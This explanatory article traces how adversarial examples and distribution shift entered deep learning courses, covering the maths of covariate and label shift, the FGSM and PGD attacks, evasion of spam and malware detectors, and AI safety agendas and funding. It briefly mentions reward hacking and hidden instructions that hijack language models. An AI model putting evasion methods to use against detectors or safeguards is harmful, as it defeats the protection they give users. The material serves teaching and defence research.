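# How adversarial examples and distribution shift became standard deep learning course content

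## What are adversarial examples and distribution shift?

Adversarial examples and distribution shift are two reasons a machine learning model that does well on its test data can fail on other data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong answer. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on, and it can arise unintentionally. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, count both among the problems in their field. General courses on deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) also teach both, although they otherwise contain little safety material.

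### The assumption behind a test set

A core course, meaning a general course on deep learning or machine learning rather than an elective on security or safety, starts from a simple recipe. A model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ takes an input $x$, say a photograph, and predicts a label $y$, say "cat". A loss function $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ gives a number for how bad the prediction is. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average loss on the $n$ training examples small:

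$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. What the builder of the model cares about is the risk itself, the loss to expect on a fresh example:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the probability distribution that examples come from. Computing the risk exactly would require the whole population of data, which nobody has, so students learn to hold back some examples as a test set. Because these examples aren't used in training, the average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of the risk.

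This works very well as long as the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Levine put this point first in the summary of what neural networks can do in *Adversarial Examples*, the slides for a 2021 lecture at Berkeley. But the estimate holds only for $p$, and the data a model receives after release may come from a different distribution. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) observed in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* that textbook methods assume that training and test distributions are identical.

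*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a case of distribution shift that its authors encountered. A startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had plenty of samples from sick patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it collected blood from university students instead. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but it could do so using differences in age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, none of which would distinguish a sick older man from a healthy one. A held-out test set would not have revealed the problem, since its samples would have come from the same two groups.

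The classifier in this story would rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. Levine also gives a medical example. Hospitals own different scanners, and some hospitals get sicker patients than others, so the marks a scanner leaves on an image can come to predict the diagnosis. Levine compares such failures to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner's body for cues.

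### Three ways a distribution can shift

One can write the joint distribution of inputs and labels as a product in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

The standard classification of shifts goes by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) For example, covariate shift occurs when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is used to classify cartoons of them. The pictures look different, but what counts as a cat or a dog hasn't changed.

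Label shift is a change in $p(y)$, the frequency of the labels, while $p(x\mid y)$ stays fixed. Wong (2022) gave the example of a model that predicts COVID test results in *Distribution shift*, lecture notes for a course at the University of Pennsylvania. The share of positive results rises and falls with each wave of the pandemic, while the way infection appears in a patient stays roughly the same.

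Concept shift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$, so that the same input now has a different correct label. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States.

The categories can be hard to apply. Wong's notes list "soda" and "pop" under covariate shift, while the textbook lists soft drink names under concept shift. Both can be right, because moving to another region changes $p(x)$ if the words appear in the input, as they would for a model that classifies the mood of a sentence, and $p(y\mid x)$ if the model has to produce the word. Another of Wong's examples does seem misplaced. In it, experts discover that they have been calling a dog a cat all along. The notes list this under label shift, but it changes the label for a given picture, which is concept shift. The textbook's rule of thumb is to assume covariate shift where the input causes the label, and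 label shift where the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

### Why no method copes with every shift

No training method can handle every possible distribution shift. The textbook shows this with an example about classifying cats and dogs. Suppose a learner receives labeled pictures from the training distribution and unlabeled pictures from the place where the model will be used. In one possible case, nothing has changed between the two. In another, the pictures are just as before but every label has flipped, so that what people used to call cats are now dogs. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it will produce the same classifier. If that classifier is wrong on a fraction $e$ of pictures in the unchanged case, it is wrong on $1-e$ of them in the flipped case. At least one of these error rates is a half or more, which is no better than tossing a coin.

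Anyone who wants a guarantee therefore has to assume something about how the two distributions relate. The most common assumption is covariate shift, and under it there is a correction that takes three lines to derive. Write $q(x)$ for the distribution of inputs in training and $p(x)$ for the distribution in use. The quantity of interest is the expected loss in use:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{p}[\ell] &= \iint \ell(\theta;x,y)\,p(y\mid x)\,p(x)\,dx\,dy \\
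&= \iint \ell(\theta;x,y)\,p(y\mid x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx\,dy \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{q}[\beta(x)\,\ell], \qquad \beta(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}
\end{aligned}$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by $q(x)$. The last step uses the assumption that $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in training and in use. The importance weight $\beta(x)$ is large for inputs that are more common in use than in training and small for inputs that are rarer. To train for the new setting, one multiplies each example's loss by its weight and minimizes the average.

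Suppose 80% of the training photographs show animals indoors and 20% outdoors, but the split is even in use. If the model errs on 5% of indoor pictures and 30% of outdoor ones, its error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% on a test set from the training distribution, but 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5% in use. Weighting each type of picture by its share in use divided by its share in training corrects the estimate from the old test set. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for indoor pictures and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for outdoor ones, so the weighted error is 0.8 × 0.625 × 5% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 30% = 17.5%.

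In practice nobody knows the two densities, but a second classifier can estimate their ratio without estimating either one. The classifier is trained on equal numbers of training inputs and inputs from the new setting, and learns to guess which group an input came from. The odds that an input $x$ came from the new setting are $p(x)/q(x)$, which is the weight. Logistic regression, a simple probabilistic classifier, models the logarithm of these odds as a function $h(x)$, so the weight is $\exp(h(x))$. The textbook advises capping the weight at some constant. The procedure needs inputs from the new setting but no labels.

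In a chapter of the volume that Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues edited, Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer trained a spam filter on one collection of 1,000 emails and applied it to nine other people's inboxes. They measured how often the filter ranked a legitimate email as more spam-like than a spam email. Their best method used about a thousand unlabeled emails from the new inbox to weight the training emails, and it cut that rate by an average of 30%.

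### Where the correction stops working

The derivation divides by $q(x)$, so it requires $q(x)>0$ wherever $p(x)>0$. This means every input that can occur in use must have had some chance of occurring in training. Statisticians call the set of inputs possible under a distribution its support, so the training support must cover the support in use. If the model is used on cartoons and the training set could never have contained one, no finite weight on photographs will correct for their absence.

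*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a small example of what happens without this condition. Twelve points are evenly spaced on a line. Every second point is in the training data and has the label 0, while the points in between are the new data and have the label 1. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no point occurs in both sets and so none changes its label. The two sets also look alike, since they interleave along the whole line. The learner must choose a threshold, predicting 1 below it and 0 above it. Any threshold that fits all six training points gets at least five of the six new points wrong.

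The supports in this example do not overlap at all, but Ben-David and colleagues pointed out that the failure would remain even if they did. Each missing point could be given some very small probability, and a learner with a sample of realistic size would still never see the points that matter. They also showed that weighting can greatly help on one task and do great damage on another that looks the same to the learner.

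This is a serious limit for deep learning. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the two standard complaints about importance weighting. The weighted estimates are correct on average but vary a great deal from sample to sample, because a few examples with huge weights can dominate. The method is also useless where the training data don't cover the new data, which is typical of problems with many input variables, such as images.

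Weighting may also be unnecessary in some cases. In the opening chapter of the 2009 volume, Amos Storkey considered a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk that goes with a given habit, so a model that had learned that risk correctly for every habit would need no correction. According to Storkey, weights help when the model is too simple to be right everywhere, as when one fits a straight line to a curve and wants it to be accurate where the new data lie. Deep networks are rarely too simple in this sense. They are more likely to have trouble with out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those unlike anything in the training distribution, and weighting can't help there because there are no similar training examples to weight.

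Label shift is easier to correct, because there are usually far fewer labels than possible inputs. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. At a new clinic, it flags 26% of all patients. If $s$ is the share of sick patients there, then $0.9s + 0.1(1-s) = 0.26$, so $s$ is 20%. With $k$ labels, the same reasoning gives $k$ linear equations, which can be solved for the new label frequencies. The weight for each label is its new frequency divided by its old one. Concept shift has no comparable correction. An abrupt change in what the labels mean requires collecting new labels and retraining the model, while slow drift is usually handled by continually updating the model on new data.

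### Adversarial examples and the arithmetic behind them

With adversarial examples the starting point is a single input that the model gets right. Somebody then looks for a small change that will make it wrong. To state this exactly one needs a threat model, which says what the attacker may change and by how much. The usual choice is a limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the change $\delta$, and the attacker looks for the change that does the most harm within it:

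$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \delta^*, \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)$$

The subscript $p$ (unrelated to the probability $p$) determines how size is measured. With $p=\infty$, the size of a change is the largest change to any one number in the input, so no pixel may move by more than $\varepsilon$. With $p=2$, it is the straight-line distance between the two images. Neither measure captures every change that leaves a picture looking the same. Lecture notes from MIT mention small rotations and shifts of the whole image, which a person hardly notices but which change many pixels by a lot. Levine's slides add that real attackers do not care about anyone's definitions, but the norm limit is still used because it makes the problem tractable.

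The maximizer may not fool the model, which may be confident enough in the right answer that even the worst allowed change leaves it correct. In a problem with two classes, this is what robustness within the limit means, because if the worst change doesn't fool the model, no other allowed change will.

A second Berkeley lecture, CS 182/282A's *Adversarial examples* (2022), works through an attack small enough to check by hand. The model is a logistic regression with ten input features. It multiplies each feature by a weight of 1 or −1, adds up the results to get a score $s$, and turns $s$ into a probability for class 1 with the formula $e^s/(e^s+1)$. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.5, and raises the features with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights.

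| Feature | Input | Weight | Altered input | Input × weight | Altered × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | −2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 8 | −4 | 1 | −3.5 | −4 | −3.5 |
| 9 | 5 | −1 | 4.5 | −5 | −4.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
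| **Score** | | | | **−3** | **2** |

The score rises from −3 to 2, and the probability of class 1 rises from about 0.05 to about 0.88. Each of the ten features changes only a little, but always in the direction that raises the score, so each adds 0.5 and together they add 5. (The slide prints the fifth altered input as 1.5, but it must be 2.5 for the slide's total of 2 to be correct.)

The general rule follows at once. For weights $w$ and a change $\delta$ the score moves by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. No term in this sum can exceed $\varepsilon|w_i|$, and each term reaches that value when $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. So the largest possible change in the score is

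$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

that is, the limit times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, drew out what this means for large inputs. If there are $n$ features and the average absolute weight is $m$, the change is $\varepsilon m n$. The limit on each feature stays the same as the input gets bigger, while the effect on the score grows in proportion to the number of features. The argument does need the weights not to shrink as fast as the features multiply. Where that holds, an image with enough pixels lets an attacker add up a great many invisible changes into one big one.

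Random noise of the same size changes the score much less, because its effects mostly cancel. In the ten-feature example, there are 1,024 ways to move every feature up or down by 0.5, and only 11 of them push the score above zero. When all weights have the same absolute value, the typical effect of random moves grows with $\sqrt{n}$ while the worst case grows with $n$, so the worst case is $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as the typical one. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 numbers, the worst case is nearly 400 times as large. This partly explains how a model can tolerate ordinary noise and still fail on noise designed to fool it.

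Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they allowed each pixel to change by 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink), the error rate rose to 99%. The failure of such a simple model was evidence against the earlier guess that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

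### Attacking and training deep networks

A deep network has no single list of weights to read the signs from. But over a short distance its loss behaves roughly like a linear function of the input, and the gradient $\nabla_x \ell$, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input number, can stand in for the weights. Substituting it into the rule above gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

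$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x, y)\big)$$

Backpropagation, which computes gradients with respect to the parameters during training, can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, so the attack takes about as much computation as one training step. FGSM finds the exact worst case for logistic regression. For a deep network it only approximates the worst case, but it can still cause many errors. With the same limit of 0.25 on handwritten digits, a type of deep network called maxout misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

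Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes one big one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it. For the $\infty$-norm, this means clipping each number to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Because the method computes a new gradient at every step, it can follow curves in the loss that FGSM ignores. Attackers often start from a random point inside the limit, which is easy to implement incorrectly. The pseudocode in the 2022 Berkeley slides clips the distance from the random starting point instead of the distance from the original image, so the result can end up as far as $2\varepsilon$ from the original image.

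PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, since the loss of a deep network can have many separate peaks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how it does in practice by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and five from CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). The runs ended at many different peaks of nearly the same height. The researchers conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, though they granted that some isolated higher peak might exist that such attacks would miss.

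The same authors put attack and defense into one formula:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which FGSM and PGD solve approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the loss is measured after the attack. To carry this out, each step of adversarial training takes a small batch of training examples, runs PGD on every one against the current model, and updates the parameters on the altered examples with their original labels. The attack has to be rerun as the model changes. Slides titled *Adversarial examples*, from a 2025 course on trustworthy AI, begin with the shortcut of generating adversarial examples once and adding them to the training data. That shortcut fails because the attacker can find different changes that fool the retrained model.

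If the loss after the attack is small for every example, then no allowed change to those examples will fool the model. This guarantee is stronger than resistance to a list of known attacks, but it covers only the changes in the threat model, and it holds only to the extent that the inner search has found the worst of them. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, training on a mixture of clean and FGSM images cut the error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead of FGSM left that error between 86% and 90%, consistent with the arithmetic about noise. Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD and got 89% accuracy on MNIST against the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% on CIFAR-10. CS 182/282A taught that adversarial training can also lower accuracy on unaltered images, in some cases by ten percentage points or more, and the 2025 slides still listed this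 trade-off as unsolved.

### How the two problems relate

An attacker who alters every input also alters the distribution of inputs. So one can treat adversarial examples as a kind of distribution shift, in which an adversary picks the worst shift available, whereas ordinarily the world just supplies one. A lemma in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) makes this exact:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta; x+\delta,y)\Big] \;=\; \sup_{Q\,:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x,y)\big]$$

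The left side is the loss when an attacker changes each input separately, and the right side is the loss under the worst distribution $Q$ in a neighborhood of the original distribution $P$. The symbol $W_\infty$ is a Wasserstein distance, and $W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$ means that one can turn $P$ into $Q$ without moving any example by more than $\varepsilon$. The proof idea is that moving every example to its worst allowed neighbor gives a distribution inside the neighborhood, so the right side is at least as large as the left. It is also no larger, because any distribution in the neighborhood comes from moving examples by at most $\varepsilon$, and no such move can raise the loss more than the worst one.

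Researchers have used this equivalence in both directions. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, began with worst-case changes to the data distribution and derived a form of adversarial training from them. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, described a game between the adversary and the learning algorithm and proved that it has an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) applies the equivalence to training data that someone has tampered with. If the tampering moved no example by more than $\varepsilon$, the adversarial training loss on the corrupted data is an upper bound on the ordinary loss on the clean data. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) extends the idea to models that learn a new task from examples in their input, with an adversary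 who may choose any distribution of tasks within a set distance of the expected one.

A defense against adversarial examples is not necessarily a defense against distribution shift, or vice versa. Adversarial training protects against any natural shift that moves each input by less than $\varepsilon$ and leaves its label unchanged, but hardly any natural shifts meet both conditions. Going from photographs to cartoons changes nearly every pixel by far more than an attacker's limit allows, and concept shift changes the labels and may leave the inputs unchanged. Importance weights don't help against an attacker because they require a sample of the future inputs, and those inputs must have had a real chance of appearing in training. Adversarial examples tend to lie where the training distribution has almost no probability.

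Levine's 2021 Berkeley slides call adversarial examples a "related (but not the same!)" problem, while the 2022 Berkeley slides call them a challenging form of distribution shift. The lemma supports the 2022 wording, and the difference in remedies supports Levine's. A practical difference is that an attacker responds to the model. Retraining the classifier changes which inputs are worst for it, but does not change the images the hospital's new scanner produces. This distinction isn't always clear. Spammers rewrite their messages once a filter starts to catch them, and the textbook lists these new messages among its ordinary examples of a distribution that changes over time.

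## When did researchers begin to call them safety problems?

Researchers began to describe distribution shift and adversarial examples as AI safety problems between 2015 and 2017. They had already been studying both for years. Work on attacks started with spam filters, and work on distribution shift started in the statistics of surveys and experiments.

### Spam filters and malware detectors

Early spam filters worked well until spammers learned to break up suspicious words with punctuation and to add words common in legitimate email. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated this contest as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with its own costs and gains.

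The filter gives each word a score for how strongly it suggests spam, adds up the scores, and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer wants to bring the total down to the threshold with the least effort. Suppose a message is 5 points over. Misspelling "lottery" would remove 3 points and take 2 units of effort, adding "meeting" would remove 2 points and take 1 unit, and adding "regards" would remove 1 point and take 1 unit. The easiest solution is to misspell "lottery" and add "meeting", which takes 3 units, and the spammer will do this only if getting the message through is worth more than that. A filter that can calculate the spammer's best move can allow for it in advance, and in the experiments such a filter did much better than an ordinary one.

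Dalvi and colleagues also pointed out that existing methods for handling changing data were not enough, because they did not account for changes that depend on the classifier.

The 2004 model assumes that the spammer knows everything about the filter. A year later Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and showed how an attacker could reverse engineer a linear filter well enough to attack it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, extended the attacks to nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. If $g(x)$ is the score that a detector uses to call a file malicious, and $x^0$ is the attacker's original file, the attacker solves

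$$\min_x\; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

where $d$ measures how much the file has changed. Their method is essentially projected gradient descent, four years before Mądry and colleagues made it the standard test for image networks.

The main target was software that detects malware in PDF files. An attacker can add content to such a file but can't easily remove any, so the threat model must be limited to additions. Even with that limit, the detectors were easy to evade. An attacker without access to the detector could train a substitute on similar data and attack that instead.

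Biggio and colleagues found that following the gradient alone can lead to files unlike any in the training data, where the detector's score means little and the attack may fail. They added a term that pulls the altered file toward known legitimate ones. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, attacks on neural networks rarely succeeded without this term but often succeeded with it, at least when the attacker knew the network. The same summary describes a warm-up experiment on handwritten digits, in which a support vector machine (a type of classifier popular before deep learning) classified an obvious 3 as a 7.

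All of this was security research. The researchers wanted to know how much damage real, or at least plausible, attackers could do.

### A strange property of image networks

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, a December 2013 paper that doesn't describe an attacker. In it, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported two findings that they considered counterintuitive. Researchers often interpreted a unit in a network by looking at the images that activated it most, but the paper found that random combinations of units were just as easy to interpret. It also found that imperceptible changes could make a network misclassify almost any image.

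They used a general-purpose optimization method to search for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give a label of their choice. They got AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, to label randomly chosen pictures "ostrich". The typical change to a pixel was less than 1% of the range from black to white.

Szegedy and colleagues showed that different networks share weaknesses that aren't just accidents of each one's training. They tested images made to fool one model on other models. A network with two hidden layers misclassified 48% of digits altered to fool a linear classifier, but only 5% of digits with random noise about twice as large. Altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely different examples. The transfer rates varied a lot between pairs of models, and some were under 10%.

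Goodfellow and colleagues tried to explain the puzzle a year later with the linear explanation and introduced FGSM. They too wanted mainly to understand and improve networks. Their attack was fast enough to use throughout training, and they reported that using it this way also made a network more accurate on ordinary digits, lowering its error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network averaged 0.78% error, about as good as the best result then known.

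Security soon became a motive again. In July 2015 Goodfellow wrote in KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that overcoming adversarial examples could help avoid security problems. By 2018 the two lines of work had largely merged. Goodfellow (2018) gave the keynote at a workshop on deep learning security, and the reading list for newcomers by Carlini (2018), a security researcher, starts with the paper by Biggio and colleagues.

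### Distribution shift before AI safety

Statistical work on distribution shift began earlier. In 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira published a paper on covariate shift, written with a view to surveys and designed experiments, in which the cases a researcher observes often differ from the population of interest. Shimodaira showed that, with enough data, importance weights are the best choice when the model is too simple to be right everywhere, and equal weights are best when the model is correct.

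The 2009 volume *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* collected work on distribution shift for a machine learning audience, motivated by the gap between textbook assumptions and practice. Even in its chapter on spam, by Bickel and colleagues, the distribution shifts because people receive different email, whether or not spammers react to the filter.

### How safety researchers adopted the two problems

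In 2015, many AI researchers signed an open letter on making AI beneficial while avoiding its pitfalls. The research agenda attached to it later appeared as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). In this agenda, "robust" is a broad term covering verification, validity, security and control.

The best-known agenda was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed five problems they considered ready for experiments. One was robustness to distributional shift. The others were negative side effects, reward hacking (a system getting a high score in a way its designers did not intend), supervision that takes too many resources to give often, and safe exploration.

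Amodei and colleagues' section on distributional shift relies heavily on existing work, including importance weighting, and cites both Shimodaira and the 2009 volume. They wrote that this problem had "a sizable body of prior work" and that side effects and reward hacking had less.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) treated distribution shift as a safety problem. Its standard was that a model in a new environment should often perform well and should detect when it is performing badly. Several of its authors had seen speech recognition systems trained on clean recordings make confident mistakes on noisy ones. A system that acts on such mistakes could do real harm, for example by falsely detecting a power shortage in some region with high confidence and overloading the grid. From a safety point of view, the covariate shift assumption has a serious drawback, because nobody can test it without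 labels from the new setting. If it is false, the system may fail without anyone noticing.

Amodei and colleagues therefore gave much of the section to methods for detecting failure. One method is to estimate a model's error rate on new, unlabeled data. This can work even when the model can't make good predictions, because the estimate only has to be high. They also discussed what a system should do once it detects a problem, such as asking a person or falling back on a cautious policy. For example, a robot that can't make out what someone is saying could move closer.

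"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses adversarial examples under reward hacking, not as one of its five problems. A reward function that is a neural network may give absurdly high scores to odd inputs, and a system that seeks reward may find them. The paper mentions attacks by people only near the end, where it lists security with privacy and fairness as related topics. This is probably because its subject is accidents, which it defines as unintended harm from poor design, and attacks are intentional. The paper was certainly written with knowledge of the research on adversarial examples, since it cites Szegedy and colleagues and thanks Goodfellow for helpful discussions.

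In February 2017, OpenAI's *Attacking Machine Learning with Adversarial Examples* called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could address in the short term. The article also called them an aspect of security. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, later published a brief on adversarial examples in its series on key concepts in AI safety.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a major research agenda, named four areas and put robustness first, ahead of monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety". Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, two of its four authors, had also worked on the 2016 agenda. The robustness section covers both problems, with one part on rare and unusual events and another on adversaries. Unusual events for a self-driving car include stop signs that are tilted, partly hidden or printed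 on somebody's shirt.

Hendrycks and colleagues described robustness as a long-standing challenge, but they wanted to change how researchers studied it. Most work on attacks allowed only changes below some small limit, and they warned against concentrating on any one such simplification. Malware, for instance, can get past a detector without resembling a harmless program in every detail.

Distribution shift is still a topic in the safety literature. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a section on distributional change that cites the 2016 agenda, though it adds that a difference between distributions does not by itself establish a failure. Safety research has not fully merged with the older research on distribution shift, however. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) treats the two as separate research communities and proposes ways for them to share methods.

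### Did the safety agendas bring the topics into courses?

The dates make it unlikely that safety researchers brought adversarial examples into teaching. Stanford had course material on fooling image networks by early 2015, more than a year before the research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which did not list adversarial examples as a separate problem. The course material is much closer in time to the papers by Szegedy and Goodfellow, which gave lecturers a surprising result and an easy way to reproduce it.

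The 2015 agenda had "robust" in its title, but it appeared at about the same time as the course material, so it had very little time to influence what was taught. Publication dates can't rule out that a lecturer might have cared about AI safety independently of any agenda. They do show that nobody needed the safety label to find the topic worth teaching.

The dates support a weaker conclusion about distribution shift. Teachers could draw on statistical work from 2000 and a book from 2009, so they didn't have to wait for safety researchers to supply the material. The dates don't show whether the 2016 agenda encouraged some of them to use it.

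### Money from safety funders

Funders linked robustness to safety slightly before the best-known agenda did. On July 1, 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, announced about $7 million for 37 research teams (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The money came from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, which contributed $1,186,000.

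At least two of the institute's grants funded research on how models handle unfamiliar data. Percy Liang received $255,160 for work at Stanford on failure detection and robustness, and Thomas Dietterich received $200,000 for work at Oregon State on anomaly detection and explanation, according to Kumar's 2016 profiles, *AI Researcher Percy Liang* and *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*.

Open Philanthropy then began to fund academics directly. In May 2017 it recommended $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and three graduate students to work on AI safety and alignment. The grant page, *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, lists three aims: a supply of new researchers, technical progress, and a better established field. Open Philanthropy later made a series of grants for research on adversarial robustness. The table draws on pages from Open Philanthropy, on pages from Good Ventures,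 a foundation that helped create Open Philanthropy, and on Longterm Wiki, which copies grant records.

| Lead researcher | University | Grant | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Good Ventures |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
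| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | Longterm Wiki |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Chaowei Xiao | Arizona State | $200,000 | Good Ventures |
| Xiangyu Zhang | Purdue | $170,000 | Open Philanthropy |
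| Cihang Xie (second grant) | UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | Good Ventures |

These twelve grants add up to about $4.9 million, not counting an earlier grant that Raghunathan received in August 2021. The stated purpose of most of them is research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", a phrase that doesn't explain how the research would improve safety. Open Philanthropy was a little more specific about a small contract to reimburse four researchers' technology costs. It expected their work to speed up progress on worst-case robustness, especially against attacks the designers had not foreseen. Distribution shift got much less attention, since only the grant to Jia was explicitly for out-of-distribution generalization as well as adversarial robustness.

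Grant funding also came late. The earliest dated grant in the table is Xie's first, from January 2021. Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras had published their paper on PGD in 2017, and Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had passed 1,000 entries by November 2019. The list stopped updating in September 2025 with 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New Pages*. It had grown by an average of roughly 180 papers a month over nearly six years, far more than a dozen grants could account for.

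Waseda University continued the list and had added 2,806 papers by September 1, 2026, or about 240 a month. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a classifier trained on Carlini's list now selects the papers, accepting any it scores at 40% or higher. Its selections also include many papers on newer attacks, such as hidden instructions that hijack a language model, but the research has clearly continued.

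Safety funding may have mattered more for the people who would later teach. Xie's second grant helped pay two graduate students, and Open Philanthropy described several of the other grants as support for early-career research. Young professors with several years of funding for robustness research have good reason to teach it, and their students may later do the same. If the grants had this effect, they strengthened a topic that was already in the curriculum.

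## How did adversarial examples enter Stanford's CS231n and spread to other courses?

Adversarial examples entered CS231n, Stanford's course on neural networks for image recognition, in winter 2015, the first time the course ran. The course covered them in a lecture on how to visualize what a network has learned, and a homework exercise had students fool a network themselves. Teachers at other universities then reused Stanford's slides, video and homework. Several also reused Ian Goodfellow's 2017 guest lecture at Stanford.

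CS231n is a computer vision course, but its first weeks cover the same material as a core deep learning course, including loss functions, backpropagation and training. People outside Stanford could also follow it, because the course put its slides, notes and assignments online. Stanford CS231n (2015) also had a Reddit forum for outside learners.

### A lecture about looking inside networks

Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy taught CS231n in 2015. Its main subject was the convolutional network, or ConvNet, a type of neural network that suits images because it applies the same small filters across the whole picture. In the slides for February 2, Li and Karpathy (2015) covered several ways to find out what a ConvNet responds to. One is to search for the image that would score highest for some class. A program can do this by computing the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, changing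 every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeating.

Li and Karpathy remarked that this kind of search seemed useful, and then asked, "Can we use this to 'fool' ConvNets?" The search can fool them because it can start from a photograph instead of a blank image. If it starts from a photograph of a school bus and aims for "ostrich", the network labels the picture an ostrich while it still clearly looks like a bus.

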